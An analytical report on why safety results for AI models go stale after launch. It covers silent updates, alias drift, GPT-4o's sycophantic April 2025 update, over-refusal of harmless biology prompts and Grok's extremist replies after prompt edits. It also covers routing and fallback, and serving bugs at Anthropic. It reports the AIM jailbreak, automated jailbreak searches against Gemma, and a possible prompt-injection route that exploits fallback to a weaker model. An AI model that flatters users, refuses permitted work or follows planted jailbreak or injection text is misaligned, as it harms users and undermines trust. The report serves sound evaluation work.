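Automated tests could supply such a pair cheaply. If both checkpoints refused 900 of 1,000 harmful requests, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between their true refusal rates would be about plus or minus 2.6 percentage points. That would be decent evidence that the red teamers' general findings about refusals still applied, but it would reveal little about persuasion. To check that, OpenAI would need to repeat a small part of the original study with new participants.

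Long agent tasks are harder to repeat often enough for a precise comparison, as the Mythos Preview results show. A few runs on the final checkpoint can still show whether it can now complete a task that the earlier one never completed, which is a simpler and often more urgent question. If its true success rate is 30%, ten runs have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. If the rate is 10%, the chance is only 65%, so ten failures would leave a real possibility that the released model can complete the task.

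## Can a model change after launch while its name stays the same?

Yes, developers routinely update models after launch without renaming them. For example, OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness within a year. Even if a developer runs every safety test on the exact checkpoint it launches, users get a different checkpoint after an update like these.

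### How developers update a model

Most updates change only the post-training. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that building a large base model takes months, while fine-tuning it is cheap enough to do regularly. OpenAI does a new round of post-training for each ChatGPT update. Its staff often test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one candidate model.

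In spring 2025, OpenAI reviewed a candidate model through automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat, conversations with experts in model behaviour, and safety tests. If the candidate still looked good, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. Some users therefore get a new model before its release.

The safety tests that could block an OpenAI launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It tested for severe risks, such as help with bioweapons, only when it thought a model might be at the frontier. It published system cards for "big new launches". An ordinary update could therefore reach users without a card and without some of the tests a card reports.

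### Aliases and dated versions

Companies that use a model through the API can often choose between a dated version and an alias that points to one. A table that a user posted on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, shows the alias "gpt-4o" pointing to "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". The person who started the thread already knew that and was asking when the alias began pointing there, but the table has no dates.

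An alias doesn't always return the newest version. Another user's table, in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, lists a GPT-4o version from November 2024 that has no alias, while "gpt-4o" still points to the August version.

OpenAI changes which model the alias "chat-latest" points to so that it keeps up with ChatGPT. OpenAI updated the alias on 24 June and 7 October, and its *Changelog* (2026) records another update on 24 November 2026 and warns that more will follow. In June, OpenAI described the alias as pointing to the Instant model in ChatGPT, but by October it pointed to the latest model available to paying subscribers. With each update, OpenAI recommended a different model family for production use. A safety result for "chat-latest" is therefore of little use without the date of the test.

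A model can change even when its name includes a version number. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API but kept the name (OpenAI, 2026).

Dated versions solve this problem only while the developer keeps them available. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI maintained its snapshots for just a few months. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), which tests whether models try to persuade people on harmful topics, reports that during the test's design, the Gemini endpoints changed twice and Google phased out earlier versions as it released new ones.

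### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, but it doesn't report how many of them used the updated model.

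The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training uses a weighted mix of such signals, so a new signal reduces the influence of the others. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

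OpenAI called this an early assessment, a week after the rollout. It published no experiment removing the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but this work had not yet produced a test that a model had to take before deployment. OpenAI decided to rely on the positive test results over the experts'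 impressions.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI judged the candidate partly by its thumbs ratings, which it had just trained the candidate to improve. A model that had learned to please people at their own expense would have done well on that measure. A few days of ratings are also weak evidence of how people fare over months, and in its first statement OpenAI blamed the update on too much attention to short-term feedback.

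Early usage and feedback over the weekend made it clear to OpenAI by Sunday, 27 April, that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it started to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours. Someone who used GPT-4o every day that week would have used at least three configurations under one name: the old model, the new model, and the new model with a different system prompt.

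OpenAI had followed its review process, but it had not measured the behaviour that changed. Repeating the same tests would not have helped, since the new version had already passed them. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its review, allow behavioural problems to block a launch, and announce even subtle updates. It hasn't published a figure for how much more sycophantic the April version was.

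### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known attempt to measure drift, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered both versions of each model through its API, so the researchers could ask them the same questions. They used the default system prompt and set the temperature to 0.1 to keep randomness low.

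| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite? (correct answers) | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Sensitive questions (answered directly) | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| The same questions inside a jailbreak (answered directly) | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
| Programming problems (code passed as delivered) | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Programming problems (code passed after removal of extra text) | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

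The sensitive questions matter most for safety. The models were supposed to refuse all 100 of them, and the researchers labelled every reply by hand. They asked each question with and without AIM, a popular jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot in a story. GPT-4 became safer in both conditions. Without the jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered six more questions than before, a small difference out of 100. With it, GPT-3.5 still answered nearly all of them.

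The prime-number result got far more attention. The first version of the paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, and Gizmodo reported that the model had gone from answering correctly nearly every time to almost never. A later version gave figures of 84.0% and 51.1%. The figures differ because the researchers changed the questions, not because GPT-4 had improved.

The first version of the test consisted of 500 numbers, all of them prime, so a model that always said "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed this out and ran their own test on 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The current version of the paper uses 500 primes and 500 composites. For June, the old and new results fit together exactly:

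*12 of 500 primes correct (2.4%) + 499 of 500 composites correct (99.8%) = 511 of 1,000 (51.1%)*

If the March result on primes also carried over, GPT-4 got 488 primes right, so it must have got about 352 of the 500 composites (70%) right to reach 84.0%. This seems to contradict the claim that it nearly always guessed "prime", but the choice of composites can explain the difference. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of these end in an even digit or a 5. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and left out any with a factor below 30, so none ended in an even digit or a 5. A model that answered "composite" only for numbers with those endings would score about 67% on the first set and zero on the second.

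GPT-4 clearly stopped reasoning on request between March and June. The prompt told it to think step by step, but its replies fell from an average of 638 characters to about four, enough for little more than "[No]". Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%, so most of its advantage over the June version came from following the instruction.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the paper shows that GPT-4's behaviour changed, not that it lost capability. The programming results support them. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which made the code fail when the researchers submitted it unedited. Once they removed the marks, the June version did better than the March version.

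Drift can still cause harm, even though the objection is right about ability. If a company's software expects bare code, it will break when the model returns anything else, even if the model could still have written bare code. Claims about refusals and sycophancy describe behaviour, so a change in behaviour is enough to make them out of date. For dangerous capabilities, a lower score after an update is weak evidence that the model has become less capable, because it may just need a different prompt. Scores can also rise because the model has become more capable, as OpenAI's 17 December update to o1 suggests.

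Average scores can also understate how much a model has changed. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. Similarly, a model's refusal rate could stay at 97% while it began to answer requests it used to refuse.

A model can answer the same question differently by chance, so Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice in their test of opinions. The March version's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of survey questions, and the June version's differed on 7.0%. Between the March and June versions, answers differed on 27% of questions, far more than chance would explain.

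### Refusals under an unchanged name

More recent evidence comes from *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025). Its system, AI Watchman, asks OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics. It starts a new round of the same requests every two weeks, and each round takes about ten days.

Overall, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, but their refusal rates on some topics changed sharply. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5's rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20% in the week of 2 September, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% the week after. OpenAI had not announced a policy change on abortion.

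These percentages rest on few pages. A topic has at most ten, and AI Watchman requests each page once per round, so the rise on Israel could amount to four refusals. Dai and colleagues therefore repeated some of the requests to GPT-4.1 100 times:

| Wikipedia page | Explicit refusals in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| History of abortion | 100 |
| Abortion | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | 75 |
| Skilled worker (an unrelated page, for comparison) | 0 |

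The model didn't comply with the other 12 requests for "Abortion" either, though it never openly refused them. These repeats show convincingly that GPT-4.1 was refusing abortion pages in September, but they are weaker evidence of a change, because nobody had made 100 attempts in July. The page on anti-abortion movements adds evidence of a change, since GPT-4.1 had not refused it in earlier rounds. If the model refused a page at a constant rate of 75%, it would go two rounds in a row without refusing it only about 6% of the time. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably increased.

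New weights probably did not cause the change in GPT-4.1. The table in the *Deprecation notice* thread still lists the alias "gpt-4.1" as pointing to a version dated April 2025, months before the change. If the table is right, the cause was more likely another part of the deployed system or, for the Israel pages, chance. Customers who use a dated version may therefore still see this kind of drift.

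The results also don't show that GPT-4.1 became safer or more dangerous, because refusing to repeat an encyclopedia article protects almost no one. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, but the model repeated more than 380 pages longer than one it had refused for that reason.

A newer study, *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), tested each model twice a day. It reports that Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral political judgments on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. On several days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training data ends) as August 2026 instead of January, and its judgments changed on exactly those days. One possible explanation is that Anthropic was sending some requests to a newer model, but the study can't confirm this from outside the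 company. A monthly test could easily have missed both changes.

Safety improved in at least one case. *It's the Thought that Counts* tested the March, May and June 2025 versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The May version very often tried to persuade people on extreme topics, which clearly broke Google's policy. The researchers told Google, and the June version made such attempts much less often, though the paper doesn't establish that this warning led to the improvement.

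### When the name leads to a successor

Developers give most new models a new name, so comparisons between generations don't strictly measure drift. These comparisons still matter to anyone who uses an alias such as "chat-latest" or whichever model ChatGPT offers.

*RefusalBench* (2026) has the cleanest design of these comparisons. It gave 141 identical biology prompts to Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, five times each. With Opus 4.7, refusals of harmless research requests rose from 32.9% to 76.6%. The model began to refuse 23 prompts that its predecessor had mostly answered, and no prompts changed in the other direction. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a result this one-sided would occur about once in four million times. On this test, the stricter model was less useful and no safer, but refusals of dual-use requests, which could serve either research or harm, were already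 at 100%, so the test could not have detected an improvement there.

Resistance to attack can fall and then recover from one model generation to the next. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used an automated search for jailbreaks against three generations of Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models. The attacks produced harmful answers 19.0% of the time for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. Mitra does not claim that these differences are statistically significant, since each model had only three runs and the Gemma 2 results varied a lot. Attacks developed against one generation succeeded only 1.4–7.9% of the time on another, so a developer that tested Gemma 3 only with its old jailbreaks would have thought the model much safer than a new search showed.

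Results for agents are also mixed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares nine pairs of older and newer models on the same 40 scenarios. Misconduct fell from the older model to the newer one in five pairs and rose in four.

Evidence from real conversations is more worrying but harder to interpret. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) sorts 14,420 health conversations from four countries by the model that answered. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1, the share that the researchers rated high-risk rose from 10.9% to 28.9% in India, from 6.2% to 34.6% in Brazil, from 4.6% to 30.4% in Nigeria and from 22.2% to 37.1% in Pakistan. People may have brought more serious problems to ChatGPT as they came to rely on it, which would raise the rate even if the models had not got worse. Comparing conversations from the same people partly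 addresses this. Among 240 users who took health questions to both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the researchers flagged 19.0% of conversations with GPT-5 and 27.8% with GPT-5.1. Those users could still have asked the two models different questions, which only a test that gives both models the same questions can rule out.

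## Can a system prompt or product change alter behaviour without changing the model?

A few lines of text in a system prompt can change how a model behaves. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt to curb the model's sycophancy, hours before it began restoring the old weights. An edit can also make a model behave much worse. The clearest examples involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, where it replies publicly to users' posts.

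### Grok in May and July 2025

On Wednesday 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that this lasted a few hours and that one of the questions came from a baseball podcast asking about a player's statistics. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, xAI said the next night that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot that answers people on X at about 3:15 on Wednesday morning. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

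SpaceDaily reports that one of Grok's replies to a user was that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject. A chatbot's account of its own behaviour is usually weak evidence, because the model may just generate a plausible reason. But the system prompt is part of the model's input when it answers, and this reply matched the company's explanation.

The same prompt accompanied every message, so one instruction could affect conversations about baseball as easily as those about South Africa. A safety test of the weights alone would have given the same result before and after the prompt was edited.

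xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but somebody had circumvented it, the company said in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised extra checks on employees' edits, a monitoring team working around the clock, and public system prompts. It had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

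It's less clear whether the May edit also caused Grok's comments that month questioning the Holocaust death toll. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) treats the two as one incident, but The Decoder noted at the time that xAI had not said whether they were connected.

The July failure was worse, and its cause was harder to spot. On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to a software update that went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update unexpectedly brought back old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted people's posts on X. The update stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI temporarily disabled the bot. In the apology quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*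 (2025), xAI said that the old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, and that the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

If that account is right, the failure needed both the old instructions and extremist posts for Grok to respond to. A test of the model alone would have included neither. Even a test with the full prompt could have missed the problem if the testers used only harmless posts.

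xAI's claim about the language model needs some qualification. On 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's political extremes with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* quotes this post, along with an announcement from 4 July that Grok had improved "significantly", so the 7 July update wasn't the only recent change. Both explanations can be partly true. The weights determine which behaviours a prompt can bring out, and the prompt affects which of them users see. The way to separate the two would be to run the same weights on the same posts, with and without the old instructions.

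A tool such as web search can have a similar effect. xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, days after the MechaHitler posts, and soon found two more problems, according to a company statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Grok 4 had no surname, so when somebody asked for it, the model searched the web and found the viral meme about MechaHitler. When asked what it thought about a topic, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said and aligned its answer with that.

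A test without web search would have missed both. Even a test with search would have missed the surname problem before 8 July, because the meme didn't exist yet. xAI responded by changing the prompt again. According to Willison, the most relevant addition was an instruction to base responses on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of earlier versions of Grok.

### Publishing and testing the prompt

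After the May incident, xAI posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site that records every edit. Willison used that record to identify the new line. Outsiders can also see the date of each published change and use the prompt text in their own tests.

A published prompt may still be incomplete, because the software can add instructions from elsewhere in the code to the text it sends the model. xAI said that in July its software was adding instructions the company thought it had retired. Outsiders could have discovered this from GitHub only if the published files had matched what the software was sending.

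Reading a system prompt also isn't enough to predict its effect. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word. Developers therefore need to test the prompt and model together.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with the system prompt from claude.ai, its consumer service, and through the API with no system prompt. Anthropic reports in the Opus 5 system card that the safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, both in single exchanges and in longer conversations.

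Neither result covers a business that writes its own prompt. The Grok incidents show that added instructions can make a model behave worse than it would with none, so the business can't safely assume that the no-prompt result is the worst case.

### ChatGPT's safety router

A product can also change its answers by sending some messages to a different model. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would start sending sensitive conversations to reasoning models within a month. By the end of September, some people who had chosen GPT-4o had noticed the effects.

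Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September. He said OpenAI had begun testing a safety router, which could switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for sensitive and emotional topics. He added that the router worked message by message, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

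A single conversation could therefore contain answers from two models, with no obvious sign of the switch. The Decoder reports that users had identified one of the models the router switched to as a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety". It also notes that OpenAI first described the router as a response to "acute distress", while Turley said it covered sensitive and emotional topics in general.

OpenAI soon also changed which model receives messages about distress. In *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (October 2025), the company says it will send them to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, when the user has selected GPT-5 Auto or any model that doesn't reason before it answers. Within about two months, a user who kept GPT-4o selected could have had such messages answered first by GPT-4o, then by a reasoning model, then by GPT-5 Instant.

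OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's default model that autumn, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. This claim is about the default model, so a person who had selected an older model would have benefited only when the router recognised a message as sensitive and sent it to an improved model.

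The router's accuracy therefore matters as much as the quality of the model behind it:

*share of bad answers = share of messages caught × destination's failure rate + share missed × chosen model's failure rate on the missed messages*

Suppose the chosen model handles 10% of sensitive messages badly and the destination model handles 2% badly. If the router catches 80% of these messages, the overall failure rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%, or 3.6%. But the router is likely to miss the subtler messages, which the chosen model may also handle worse. If that model fails on 25% of the missed messages, the overall rate rises to 6.6%, more than three times the destination model's 2%.

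### What "with fallback" means for Claude Opus 5.5

When Claude Fable 5's classifiers hand a cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8, Anthropic calls it fallback, and Claude Opus 5.5 works in a similar way. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes what happens for each kind of request:

| What the classifiers flag | Opus 5.5 selected | Opus 5 selected |
|---|---|---|
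| Higher-risk offensive cybersecurity, such as writing exploits or penetration testing | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology, toxicology or molecular design | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Some work on building frontier language models | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Blocked | Blocked |

In Anthropic's apps, fallback is more visible than ChatGPT's router was. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The switch also lasts longer, since the conversation stays on the older model until the user changes it back. If the flagged message is still in the conversation, it can then trigger another fallback. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Through the API, fallback is off unless the customer sets it up, and a flagged request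 returns a notice that the model has stopped.

The same request to "Opus 5.5" can therefore produce an answer from an older model, a pause or no answer at all. This complicates benchmarks too, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that independent evaluators of Claude Fable 5 had to choose whether to measure the model alone or the service with its refusals and fallbacks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, labels its Fable 5 result "with fallback". About 8% of the tasks in its main index went to Opus 4.8.

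That share would have little effect on the average score. If Opus 4.8 scored 25 points lower on those tasks and every task counted equally, the overall score would fall by 2 points. But the effect can be far larger on a subject the classifiers target, as with Fable 5's cybersecurity results.

Anthropic can also change how often requests fall back to another model, and which model receives them, without retraining Fable 5. Soon after Fable 5's launch, its biology classifiers were sending routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer to Opus 4.8, according to Silicon Canals. Anthropic later adjusted the safeguards so that healthcare professionals could get more help from Fable 5 itself. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that dual-use requests still fall back, now to Opus 5. A biology score for Fable 5 "with fallback" measured in its first week may therefore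 be out of date, even if the weights haven't changed.

Silicon Canals reports that another safeguard on Fable 5 lowered the quality of the model's answers about frontier AI development with no notice to users, and that Anthropic disclosed it only in a 319-page system card. Somebody testing Fable 5 on that subject would have seen the right model's name on the answers and concluded that the model was weaker than it was. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic sends such requests to Opus 5 and labels the switch, so testers can at least tell the two models' answers apart.

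### Whose safety figures apply?

The relevant figures for an answer's content are those of the model that wrote it. The chance of receiving that answer also depends on the classifier or router, so its record matters too. An accurate system card for the model a user selected can contain little information about a message that another model handled.

Fallback to an older model deliberately makes a service less capable in risky fields, but it can also lose some improvements in behaviour. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 has the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which simulates thousands of situations to look for misconduct. Opus 5 had scored better than Opus 4.8. A user who selects Opus 5.5 and asks for help with penetration testing may therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8, which did worse on this audit than both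 of its successors.

On other measures, the older model may be safer. The Opus 5.5 system card reports that when Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without its production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than the other models in the comparison. Falling back to the older model could therefore make a refusal more likely. Users can't assume that either model is at least as safe as the other's results indicate.

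Switching models mid-task could make prompt injection easier. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including web pages and files, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 resisted hidden instructions in coding and browsing tasks better than Opus 4.8 did. An attacker might therefore plant text that looks like an offensive cybersecurity request, wait for the switch to Opus 4.8, and then try an injection on the weaker model. This is only a possibility, but testing either model on its own would not reveal it. Testers would have to test the whole service, including the switch.

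### Memory and personal settings

Memory adds material from earlier conversations to what the model reads, and this can change more than the tone of an answer. Anthropic's classifiers also check memory, so a harmless new question could in principle be routed to Opus 4.8 because of an old conversation about malware. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o more sycophantic. Both are reasons to test accounts with a history as well as new ones.

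A personality setting that asks for a warmer or blunter tone probably works like a small addition to the system prompt, and could affect sycophancy in the same way. The user's age can also affect behaviour. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra applies age-appropriate limits to users under 18 more consistently than its predecessor did, so a refusal rate measured on adult accounts may not hold for teenagers.

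## Do the servers run the model that was tested?

The servers usually run the same weights that were tested, but the serving software can change the answers. This software formats each message for the model, runs the model's calculations and picks each word of the reply. In August 2025, three bugs in it made some of Claude's answers worse. That same month, one downloadable model scored from 37% to 93% on a mathematics test, depending on which company hosted it.

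There is less evidence on safety, and most of it comes from experiments on small models. In these, a low-precision copy may refuse far less often than the original, somewhat more often, or about as often.

### How the same weights can give different answers

A model generates its reply one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software then picks either the most probable token or a random one, weighted by probability.

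Computers round the numbers in these calculations, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 disappears in the rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Chips differ in how they order the additions, and so do compilers, the programs that translate a model's operations into instructions for a chip. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the rest of the reply then builds on that token.

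Several other parts of the service can also vary:

| Part of the service | What can differ |
|---|---|
| Precision | How many digits the server keeps for weights and intermediate results |
| Sampling code | How the software picks a token, including any penalty for repetition |
| Chat template | The markers that show the model where each speaker's turn begins and ends |
| Context-window configuration | How much text the server can handle at once |
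| Batching and caching | Which requests the server processes together, and which earlier results it reuses |

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, measured how much the serving program affects a model's results. They ran five open models on five popular programs and a reference implementation, using the same chip and 16-bit precision and always picking the most probable token. The choice of program often made little difference. Qwen3 30B's scores on a set of school mathematics problems varied by less than 0.1 percentage points across programs. But on the same problems, a smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, scored 78.5% on the reference implementation and 61.9% on Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.

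Much of that gap came from two hidden defaults. Ollama inserted an extra marker at the start of the prompt. It also penalised the model for repeating tokens, which interfered with its step-by-step reasoning. Removing the marker raised the score by about 7 points, and removing the penalty raised it by about 12, but these were separate experiments, so the gains can't be added together. After the researchers matched such settings, smaller differences remained, and no single optimisation consistently raised or lowered scores.

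A serving program can also reproduce one model's behavior but change another's. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues tested three models of roughly a billion parameters each in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026). vLLM, an open-source program built for serving many users at once, matched the reference scores almost exactly for Llama and Gemma, but differed significantly on 10 of 11 measures for Qwen.

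### Three bugs in Anthropic's servers

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers can use it through Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that degraded Claude's answers between early August and mid-September.

The first bug sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens of text at once. From 5 August, about 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests went to servers configured for this version and got worse answers. Anthropic doesn't explain why this configuration harmed short requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.

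Some people were affected more than those averages suggest, because once a request had reached the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

The second bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its own API. The software then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so the answer to an English question might have a Thai word in the middle. Code sometimes contained obvious syntax errors.

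The history of the third bug begins in December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature, the setting for randomness, was zero. The model computed probabilities in 16-bit precision, but the compiler converted some steps to 32-bit because the chip runs those faster. Two parts of the calculation could then produce different most probable tokens, and the correct one could be dropped. Anthropic added a workaround.

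In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code to remove the cause and took out the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault. The software used a shortcut called approximate top-k to find the most probable tokens quickly, and this shortcut returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the fault appeared could depend on which operations ran just before or after, and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic eventually replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which was slightly less efficient.

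The three routes to Claude had very different experiences:

| Bug | Anthropic's API | Amazon Bedrock | Google Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour; fix complete by 16 September | At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests; fix complete by 18 September | Under 0.0004% of requests; fix complete by 16 September |
| Corrupted text | Opus 4 and 4.1 on 25–28 August; Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September | Unaffected | Unaffected |
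| Faulty token selection | Haiku 3.5 until 4 September; probably Opus 3 until 12 September; possibly Sonnet 4 | Unaffected | Unaffected |

Anthropic published the postmortem on 17 September, so the Bedrock date was presumably a forecast or a later edit.

### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic normally checks infrastructure changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and tries them on a small group of users first. It says these checks missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and because the scores were noisy. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints didn't point to one cause.

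The first bug was hard to detect. Suppose Claude normally gets 90% of a 1,000-question benchmark right. Misrouting 0.8% of the questions would lower the score by only about 0.7 points, even if every misrouted answer were wrong. Chance alone typically moves such a score by about one point. If 16% were misrouted, the loss could have reached 14 points, but only a test run through the public servers at the right hour would have caught it. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

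Anthropic also wrote that it never reduces model quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". Users commonly suspect that it does, but outsiders have no direct way to check the claim. The statement also doesn't cover what precision the servers use in normal operation.

In the postmortem, Anthropic lists safety evaluations among its routine checks but gives no figures for refusals, jailbreaks or any other safety behaviour on the faulty servers. The third bug could plausibly have affected refusals, because whether a model refuses depends heavily on the first few tokens of its reply. If the software dropped the most probable opening, the model might have begun to comply or refused in other words. Running a refusal benchmark on the faulty code would have helped to settle this.

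### Claude Code in spring 2026

Quality complaints returned the following spring, but this time the servers were not at fault. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces them to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
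- On 26 March, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the software clear it again on every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. It removed the line on 20 April after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

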